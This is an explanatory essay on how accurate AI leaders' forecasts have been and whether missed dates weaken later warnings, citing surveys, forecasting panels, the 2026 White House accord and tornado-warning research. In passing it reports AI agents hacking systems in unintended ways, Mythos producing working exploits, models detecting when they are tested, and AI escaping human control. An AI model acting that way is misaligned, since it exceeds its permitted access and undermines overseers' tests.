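AI also ranked only 22nd among the issues voters considered most important. Even so, some Republicans in close races publicly disagreed with Trump. Senator Susan Collins called for a balance between AI's promise and its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI".

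### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after calling the warnings a conspiracy, Trump signed a one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with some of the people who had issued them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX promised internal controls, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards. They also promised to make sure their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership.

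Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had not led the call for a slowdown, was apparently the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) quotes a source who said he started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he pitched the idea at that dinner, held for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

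Reporters mostly attributed the accord to accidents and politics. Basu described it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The Reuters report in The Straits Times mentioned the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, local opposition to data centers and the November elections. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) pointed to growing calls for tighter guardrails. None of them gave a forecast as the reason.

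Amodei's essay may still have mattered. It had made slowing down a subject of national debate, and its first step, outside evaluators, resembles the accord's outside auditors. Amodei noted the similarity in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), without claiming credit. But the parts of his plan that appear in the accord are the ones that an accident could justify. The reported terms omit the part that depended most on his forecast, a limit on how fast a company may develop AI. Basu summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the industry police itself.

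The accord also gave both sides a political stake in avoiding accidents. Neither Trump nor the executives can now plausibly deny responsibility if something goes wrong, as Basu (2026) argued in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*. That may make them more careful, or more reluctant to admit problems.

In October, Anthropic took its own first step by giving six METR employees access similar to its staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a complete pause as impossible and undesirable, because he thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic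 would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when its signatories met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The earliest date in Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months is March 2027.

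## How accurate the leaders were compared with other forecasters

Simon, Hinton and Amodei each expected at least one development too soon. Testing whether AI leaders do this more often than other people requires a set of their forecasts that wasn't chosen for being wrong, and other people's forecasts for comparison.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected by searching literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the median if a source reported many experts' opinions.

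Predicted dates were often 50 years apart, but many predictions gave a similar wait. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One cynical explanation is that a machine 20 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the date during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

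The comparison between experts and others depended on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column recorded the method behind each prediction, with "expert authority" meaning roughly an expert's unexplained judgement. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life profile of Shakey, counted as an expert.

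Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. Among people outside AI and futurism, half the predictions were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23 percent among AI researchers and 8 percent among people working on AGI. So the people closest to the work did expect it to succeed soonest. The predictions were still bunched after the correction, except among the outsiders. But bunching alone can't show that a forecast is wrong, since a forecast of twenty years was inaccurate in 1960 and may turn out to be fairly accurate for 2010.

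### Why famous misses are a biased sample

According to Muehlhauser, about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in this collection came from the earliest AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Editors are also more likely to print a startling date than a dull one. Armstrong's method made the collection even less representative by treating a whole poll as one prediction. Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, nearly three quarters of whom expected to wait more than 20 years, would count no more than a single remark by Minsky.

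Forecasters also attract less ridicule when a machine appears earlier than they predicted, because people discuss the machine rather than the forecast, even if the forecast was 30 years off. When a machine fails to appear by the predicted date, anyone can look up the forecast and see that it was wrong.

Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) scores five predictions by Musk, Altman, Amodei and the industry in general, and counts three failures and no clear successes. These were bold claims that had made news, and the scorecard is a reasonable guide to how such claims turn out. But it includes no forecasts by anyone more cautious, so it can't show whether more cautious forecasters would have done better.

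### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid some of this bias because the organisers decide whom to ask. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave a median date of around 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence and a 90 percent chance of it by 2075.

AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. It invites every author it can reach from leading AI conferences and journals, does not mention risk in the invitation, and pays people to answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15 percent of those contacted in 2023 took part. Katja Grace, the director of AI Impacts, thinks policymakers should treat the answers as rough estimates.

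*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives a combined forecast of 2061 from 352 researchers in 2016 and 2059 from 738 researchers in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a forecast of 2047 from 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The forecast moved two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release.

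Nobody can score those dates yet, but the surveys also asked about smaller milestones. Seven years after the 2016 survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed its 32 milestones and judged that the researchers had, on the whole, got the pace "just right". This fits Levermore's finding that some of their forecasts were too early and others too late.

They did much worse on mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, from December 2024. Todd reports that the median date respondents gave for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. The question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example.

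In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late.

Some of that gap may depend on what counts as AI solving a problem. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is about a system that works independently and whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from seventeen forecasters on that site was December 2035.

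A median of 2054 also leaves some chance of an early solution. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, they were giving AI about a 5 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2026. The result is therefore surprising, but it doesn't refute their forecast. However, Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, which is harder to explain as luck.

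In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a result whose timing nobody could predict. They argued that people can predict how long steady work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Anyone who predicts when AI will arrive by extending a trend in computing must therefore show that no new ideas are needed. The argument is still good, but the proof complicates it, because steady work on AI has now helped produce a new idea in mathematics.

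### The panel and Todd's scores

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 330 experts for forecasts. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments for forecasting world events.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. Spread evenly over the years, the median implies about an 8 percent chance by the end of 2026. The panel was therefore slightly less surprised than the researchers of 2024, though its question was easier.

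Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He had argued that March that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he compared forecasts, including his own, with what had happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hundreds of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days | Todd: 32 percent solved by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
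| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems from programming contests | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
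| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical error was even larger than his. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress, and that AI experts had come closer but had also underestimated it. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

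The time-horizon forecasts were out of date before the survey closed. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the longest horizon at the start of that period was 1.5 hours. The three groups' medians for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

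Todd traces his own errors to two habits. After progress sped up in 2024, he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated each percentage point on a test as equally hard to gain, although a rise from 10 to 20 percent takes about as much progress as a rise from 2 to 4. A forecaster who sees a score double from 2 to 4 percent and expects 6 percent next will soon be predicting scores that are far too low.

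### How much to discount what executives say

Todd suggests multiplying company leaders' timelines by one to three, so if they predict something in six months, he expects it in six to 18. Hinton's own correction to his radiology forecast was at the top of this range. Simon's forecast was further off, because the computer chess champion he predicted in ten years took 40.

The leaders' forecasts are much earlier than the panel's, even after a severe discount. In February 2025 Amodei said that a "country of geniuses" would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027. Tripling the wait from then to the end of 2027 gives a date in 2033. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Together, those answers imply a 50 percent chance of AGI by about 2057.

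Some of that gap comes from differing definitions. To count as AGI under the panel's definition, AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what people cost. More than half the panel must also agree that AGI has arrived. The AI systems Amodei calls geniuses could transform science before they meet that standard in every office job.

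Todd's rule rests on a short period in which AI was speeding up, so it may not hold for forecasts of five or ten years. The comparison with the panel favours the executives in some ways. They choose what to predict and can say "possibly", while panel members must put a number on every question. Executives have also seen unreleased models and can assign staff to make a forecast come true, as OpenAI did with its research intern forecast.

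Lack of skill alone does not explain the superforecasters' poor showing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. They gave even odds that by 2028 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time; the experts' date was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

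### Test scores, revenue and jobs

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, make forecasts easy to score because they have clear answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts from 421 people, most of whom came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of the forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a set of machine learning research problems, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on fixing software bugs.

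The FrontierMath result overstates the respondents' accuracy, because some answered after OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before it. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Cotra finished third out of 421, although her 2020 report had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. People who are good at forecasting next year's test scores may therefore not be much better than others at forecasting AGI.

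Unlike most jobs, test problems usually have clear instructions and quick feedback. AI companies also put special effort into doing well on well-known tests. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. The proofs of 2026 suggest that the gap was small in mathematics, but there is less such evidence for other work.

The 421 forecasters were much less accurate about events outside the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They underrated this specific danger even though three quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level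 AI above 10 percent. They also overrated public alarm, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6 percent did.

Most forecasters on LEAP expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. The leaders look worse on these questions. Hinton's clearest mistake was about the demand for radiologists, and Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs goes well beyond the evidence so far. But customers took up AI faster than nearly everyone predicted, as the revenue shows, so it would be wrong to say that leaders are right about capability and wrong about adoption. Employers have bought a great deal of AI but have so far not dismissed workers on the scale that Amodei feared.

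### Musk's next year and Marcus's bets

Todd's mild verdict does not fit Elon Musk. Intelligibberish reports that Musk has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running, and that one of his dates, the end of 2025, has passed without it. In 2016, Muehlhauser noticed that the median published forecast for human-level AI was getting about a year later every year. Musk's predicted dates are much nearer, but they slip at the same rate. If he keeps repeating the forecast, he may eventually be right, but that would not be evidence of foresight.

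In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then. In 2024, Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. Musk accepted neither bet, and Marcus would have won the second. A public bet is a good test of a forecast because both sides have to agree beforehand on what would count as the forecast coming true.

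Marcus has been less reliable about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict that mathematics would progress rapidly with AI. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Fourteen months after Schmidt's forecast, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

Other confident denials have held up. In his study of 2015 and 2016, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. He defined it as a machine that could match the typical worker in 95 percent of occupations after at most six months' training, and no such machine existed ten years later. He was much less sure when it would arrive, and gave a 70 percent chance that it was between 10 and 120 years away.

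## Whether missed dates make people discount later warnings

Musk has kept his audience through years of wrong dates, but many people who worry about AI doubt that they would keep theirs. In mid-2023, soon after Hinton and the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction, a specialist in existential risk described on the Effective Altruism Forum how this could happen if AI able to cause extinction were more than ten years away. By 2028, people would have seen AI's benefits and some everyday harms but no catastrophe, and politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look foolish. Leaders would then be harder to persuade as the danger approached its worst.

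Another member of the forum replied that even if transformative AI took 20 or 30 years, the AI of 2033 would be impressive enough to make people expect more. The specialist thought this quite likely. A third member expected useful and apparently harmless systems to convince people that the worriers had delayed something wonderful.

Events up to December 2026 favour the more hopeful view, that missed dates do not make people discount later warnings. Most American voters polled that September believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. But AI advanced quickly in the three years to then, so there is little evidence of how people react when progress disappoints. The closest case was the launch of GPT-5, after which two White House officials promptly said that those worried about AI had been wrong.

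*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post by a longtime member of the LessWrong community, asks people worried about AI to pause and reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 feels basically like 2025. It calls this a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. The post treats AI as a real danger, but compares talk about it to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. It argues that frightening people makes sense when a danger is immediate, but that when a danger unfolds over decades, fear exhausts people without making them any safer.

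The first commenter objected that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period and did not expect anything terrible by 2028. The objection is sound, because a quiet 2028 would be only weak evidence against a forecast that gave powerful AI a small chance of arriving by then. Choosing a review date in advance is still a good idea, because it makes it harder to keep postponing the predicted danger without noticing. It would work better if each forecaster also wrote down how much a quiet year should change their mind.

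### Few failed predictions of catastrophe

Late in 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount AI safety advocates because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A writer who shared the advocates' concerns then searched for the failed predictions.

Some critics compare the fear of AI to earlier panics about technology, but many of the leading experts on AI are themselves giving the warning. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, not that trains would end the world. When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop a particle collider that he thought might create a black hole and swallow the Earth, physicists firmly rejected his claim.

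The Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits, is a more awkward comparison because a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm. January 2000 passed quietly largely because programmers had spent years fixing the software, and many people then concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

The writer also asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe whose dates had passed, and received none that qualified. Several replies instead cited proposals for strict rules. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society had recommended outside audits and other controls for models trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations, saying these models might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level. The threshold was probably too low, but recommending precautions against a possible disaster is different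 from predicting that it will happen.

The search was informal, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them agreed with the writer. Musk's 2014 warning of "something seriously dangerous" within ten years at most is close to a counterexample, although it was too vague to score. Still, leaders have missed many more dates for AI capabilities than for disasters. The writer accepted that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within about ten years.

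### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-2

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as an early false alarm. OpenAI at first withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version and released a much smaller one. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the phrase "too dangerous to release" as if it were OpenAI's.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications", including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected that other researchers could reproduce the model. OpenAI did not forecast a catastrophe or give a date.

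Academics who worked on language processing mostly reacted badly when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but noted that it could not see every threat.

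The announcement was probably too cautious about this particular model. Other groups had released larger language models since August, so OpenAI's restraint alone cannot explain why nobody saw much misuse. But OpenAI had claimed only that misuse was possible, and the Middlebury team confirmed this.

Critics cited the GPT-2 episode to cast doubt on another warning in 2026. In April Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and two months later it began selling a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called the pattern "Scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic founders had signed the GPT-2 announcement. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the warning.

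The GPT-2 episode is a reason to ask a company for evidence when it warns about its own product. Anthropic had much better evidence of danger for Mythos in 2026 than OpenAI had for GPT-2. The Decoder reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The later release does not show that the warning was false, because Anthropic had said in April that it would develop safeguards first and then make models of this class widely available.

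### What one miss should cost

In an example with invented numbers, a listener like the one weighing Hinton's error about radiologists cannot tell whether a forecaster is careful or careless and thinks the two equally likely. She assumes that careful forecasters miss their dates 40 percent of the time and careless ones 90 percent. She would think a warning 60 percent likely to be true if it came from a careful forecaster and 20 percent if it came from a careless one. She therefore starts out thinking the warning 40 percent likely to be true, the average of the two.

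Then the forecaster misses a date. The chance that he is careful falls to $0.4/(0.4+0.9)$, or about 31 percent, and her belief in the warning falls to

$$0.31 \times 60\% + 0.69 \times 20\% \approx 32\%.$$

She should discount the warning but has no reason to dismiss it. Further misses cost less and less:

| Dates missed in a row | Chance that the forecaster is careful | Belief in the warning |
|---|---|---|
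| None | 50% | 40% |
| One | 31% | 32% |
| Two | 16% | 27% |
| Three | 8% | 23% |

Her belief never falls below the 20 percent she would give a careless forecaster's warning, however many dates he misses. If his first date had been right, her belief would have risen to 54 percent. That change is larger than the fall after one miss because she expects careless forecasters to be right only rarely. The figures in the table are calculated as if the misses were independent, so they overstate the effect of several misses that share a cause.

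She should still take a precaution that costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if the chance of the loss is greater than $C/L$. When the loss is ten times the cost, the threshold is 10 percent, and she would still act after three misses. When the loss is only three times the cost, the threshold is about 33 percent, and a single miss is enough to stop her. Missed dates therefore weaken the case most for precautions that are expensive relative to the loss they would prevent.

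Earthquake researchers use similar reasoning. According to *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, an alert system is useful only to people for whom a missed earthquake does more harm than a false alert, so its users must tolerate some false alerts.

### Evidence from tornadoes and other hazards

Real listeners may not reason this way. Some of the best evidence of how people respond to false alarms comes from tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter studied American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004, comparing places by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries.

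The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80 percent of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. James Spann, a forecaster there, had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made residents of the southeastern United States less likely to act on tornado warnings. Neither a county's false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with their county's actual rate. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

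Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which people cannot misreport, but had to infer that residents had ignored the warnings. Lim and colleagues relied on what people said about their own behaviour. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues reviewed the research on warning accuracy and public response and called it incomplete and inconclusive. False alarms probably do make people less responsive to later warnings, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and it is not strong enough to appear in every study.

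The form of a warning also matters. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington found that people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). A briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) recommends transparency from agencies because it can reduce scepticism about the message and its source.

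People can also be forgiving of a warning when the predicted event doesn't happen. In 1976 and 1977, officials evacuated people from around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, and no major eruption followed. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, later assessments judged the evacuation justified, while failures to warn at other volcanoes drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that people don't see a quiet week as a failed prediction.

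These findings apply only partly to AI, where missed dates may have a larger effect. Alabama residents know that tornadoes happen and have seen the damage, so a false alarm makes them doubt the warning without doubting that tornadoes are dangerous. Nobody has seen an AI cause human extinction, so a missed date may lead people to doubt that it could happen at all.

Other differences could make the effect smaller. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours, and people in some counties hear many, while most AI forecasts take years to resolve. If people don't keep track of false alarms in their own county, few will remember what a chief executive said about code in March 2025. But journalists and political opponents do remember, and they can remind everyone else. Unlike taking shelter, slowing down AI also requires the agreement of officials, who may pay closer attention to a forecaster's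 record.

### Experiments on AI warnings

No experiment in this literature has shown people an AI forecaster's missed date and then measured their response to a new warning. Researchers have instead tested whether naming an early date makes people more concerned and whether talk of extinction distracts them from other harms.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the earlier dates did not generally increase concern about job losses, or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Together, the three groups given dates were more worried about unemployment than the fourth, but wanted the same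 policies.

Only the 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than claims of imminent disruption. If so, an early date can weaken a warning even before the date passes. That explanation is a guess. With about 600 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects, and responses to one short text about jobs are weak evidence of how people respond to months of news about extinction. Officials may also respond differently, as they did in RAND's wargames, where assumed dates changed participants' advice.

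People may want the government to act even without a forecast date. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew little about AI and automation, but that pessimism about the effects on work was widespread.

The worry that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms is older than ChatGPT, but it became prominent in 2023. That year Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes their editorial. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits.

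Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

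Hoes and Gilardi's finding is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry only a fixed amount about AI. It provides little evidence about budgets, which are fixed, at least in the short run. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, points out that the finding leaves open how such warnings affect institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

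### Warnings without a date

If missed dates weaken later warnings, forecasters could leave dates out. Elmore (2025) argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models. She thought people should choose projects that make sense on many timelines, and criticised those who abandon a project that would peak in 2029 for a worse one that finishes sooner. She wrote that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

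OpenAI gave no date when it warned about GPT-2, yet critics still treat the warning as a failed prediction. Forecasters who leave out the date can't get it wrong, but listeners may assume one. An undated warning is also harder to test, which gives sceptics another reason to ignore it.

A conditional commitment depends on an event instead of a date. For example, a company could promise that if a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, it will not release the model until specified safeguards work. Such a promise places little burden on the company if the capability never arrives, and it takes effect on time if the capability arrives early. The threshold is hard to choose and measure, however. One based on computing power, such as The Future Society's, can become outdated as ordinary models grow. One based on capability requires reliable tests, and models can increasingly detect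 when they are being tested. Companies can also still rely on forecasts to judge whether a threshold has been met, as Anthropic did when it said, based on what it expected, that it had met its threshold for faster AI development.

Giving a range with probabilities is more honest than naming a single year, and the weather experiments suggest that people can use such forecasts. A range does not prevent careless criticism, however. Critics accused Hinton of crying wolf within two years of his 2023 forecast, although his range runs to 2043. The main advantage of publishing the odds is that the forecaster can later show what the forecast was.

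In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on preventing dangerous AI and more on coping with it. They see alignment as only one of many defences and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs protection even from unaligned models. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

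Resilience suits an uncertain timeline because much of it is useful even if the forecasts are wrong. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether or not an AI launched the attack. But resilience helps much less against a superintelligence that has escaped human control, because that disaster could leave society unable to recover. The term is also becoming fashionable. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500 percent in a year.

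### The case for naming a short date

Several people who replied to Elmore thought dates were too useful to leave out. One pointed out that timing affects whether the current American administration will make the most important decisions about AI, whether the people in charge will remember what was said in 2025, and when philanthropists should spend their money. Another wanted to know whether minor accidents would come early enough to alert people. Benjamin Todd replied that most people outside the field had never heard the arguments for short timelines. Anyone who believes powerful AI is three years away but says only that it is coming "eventually" is withholding information that listeners could use.

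The critic titotal objected that investors who heard AI was close might rush to fund it, and that people might stop listening to anyone whose bold prediction failed. Ben West, the corresponding author of a paper that Elmore may have had in mind, had shared the worry about investors before publication but did not think events had confirmed it. The investors who contacted him mostly wanted to back start-ups that build on existing models, not companies racing to develop new ones. In his experience, getting people to take short timelines seriously was almost the same as getting them to care about the risk. He acknowledged that the people who contacted him were not a representative sample.

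His reply does not address the second objection. People disagree about that objection partly because they have different ideas of how influence works. A commenter cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that campaigning for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. On that view, a false alarm uses up some of the campaigners' credibility. Elmore answered that campaigners gain influence by using it, and that people respond better to an accident if they already know the proposed remedy. Her answer is more convincing for a demand than for a date, because repeating a demand can make it familiar, while repeating a date that has passed only reminds people that the forecast was wrong.

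Stating dates openly can also calm people, because newcomers would otherwise hear only rumours. One defender of timeline research noted that the published models sometimes give later dates than the talk at AI companies and at parties around San Francisco.
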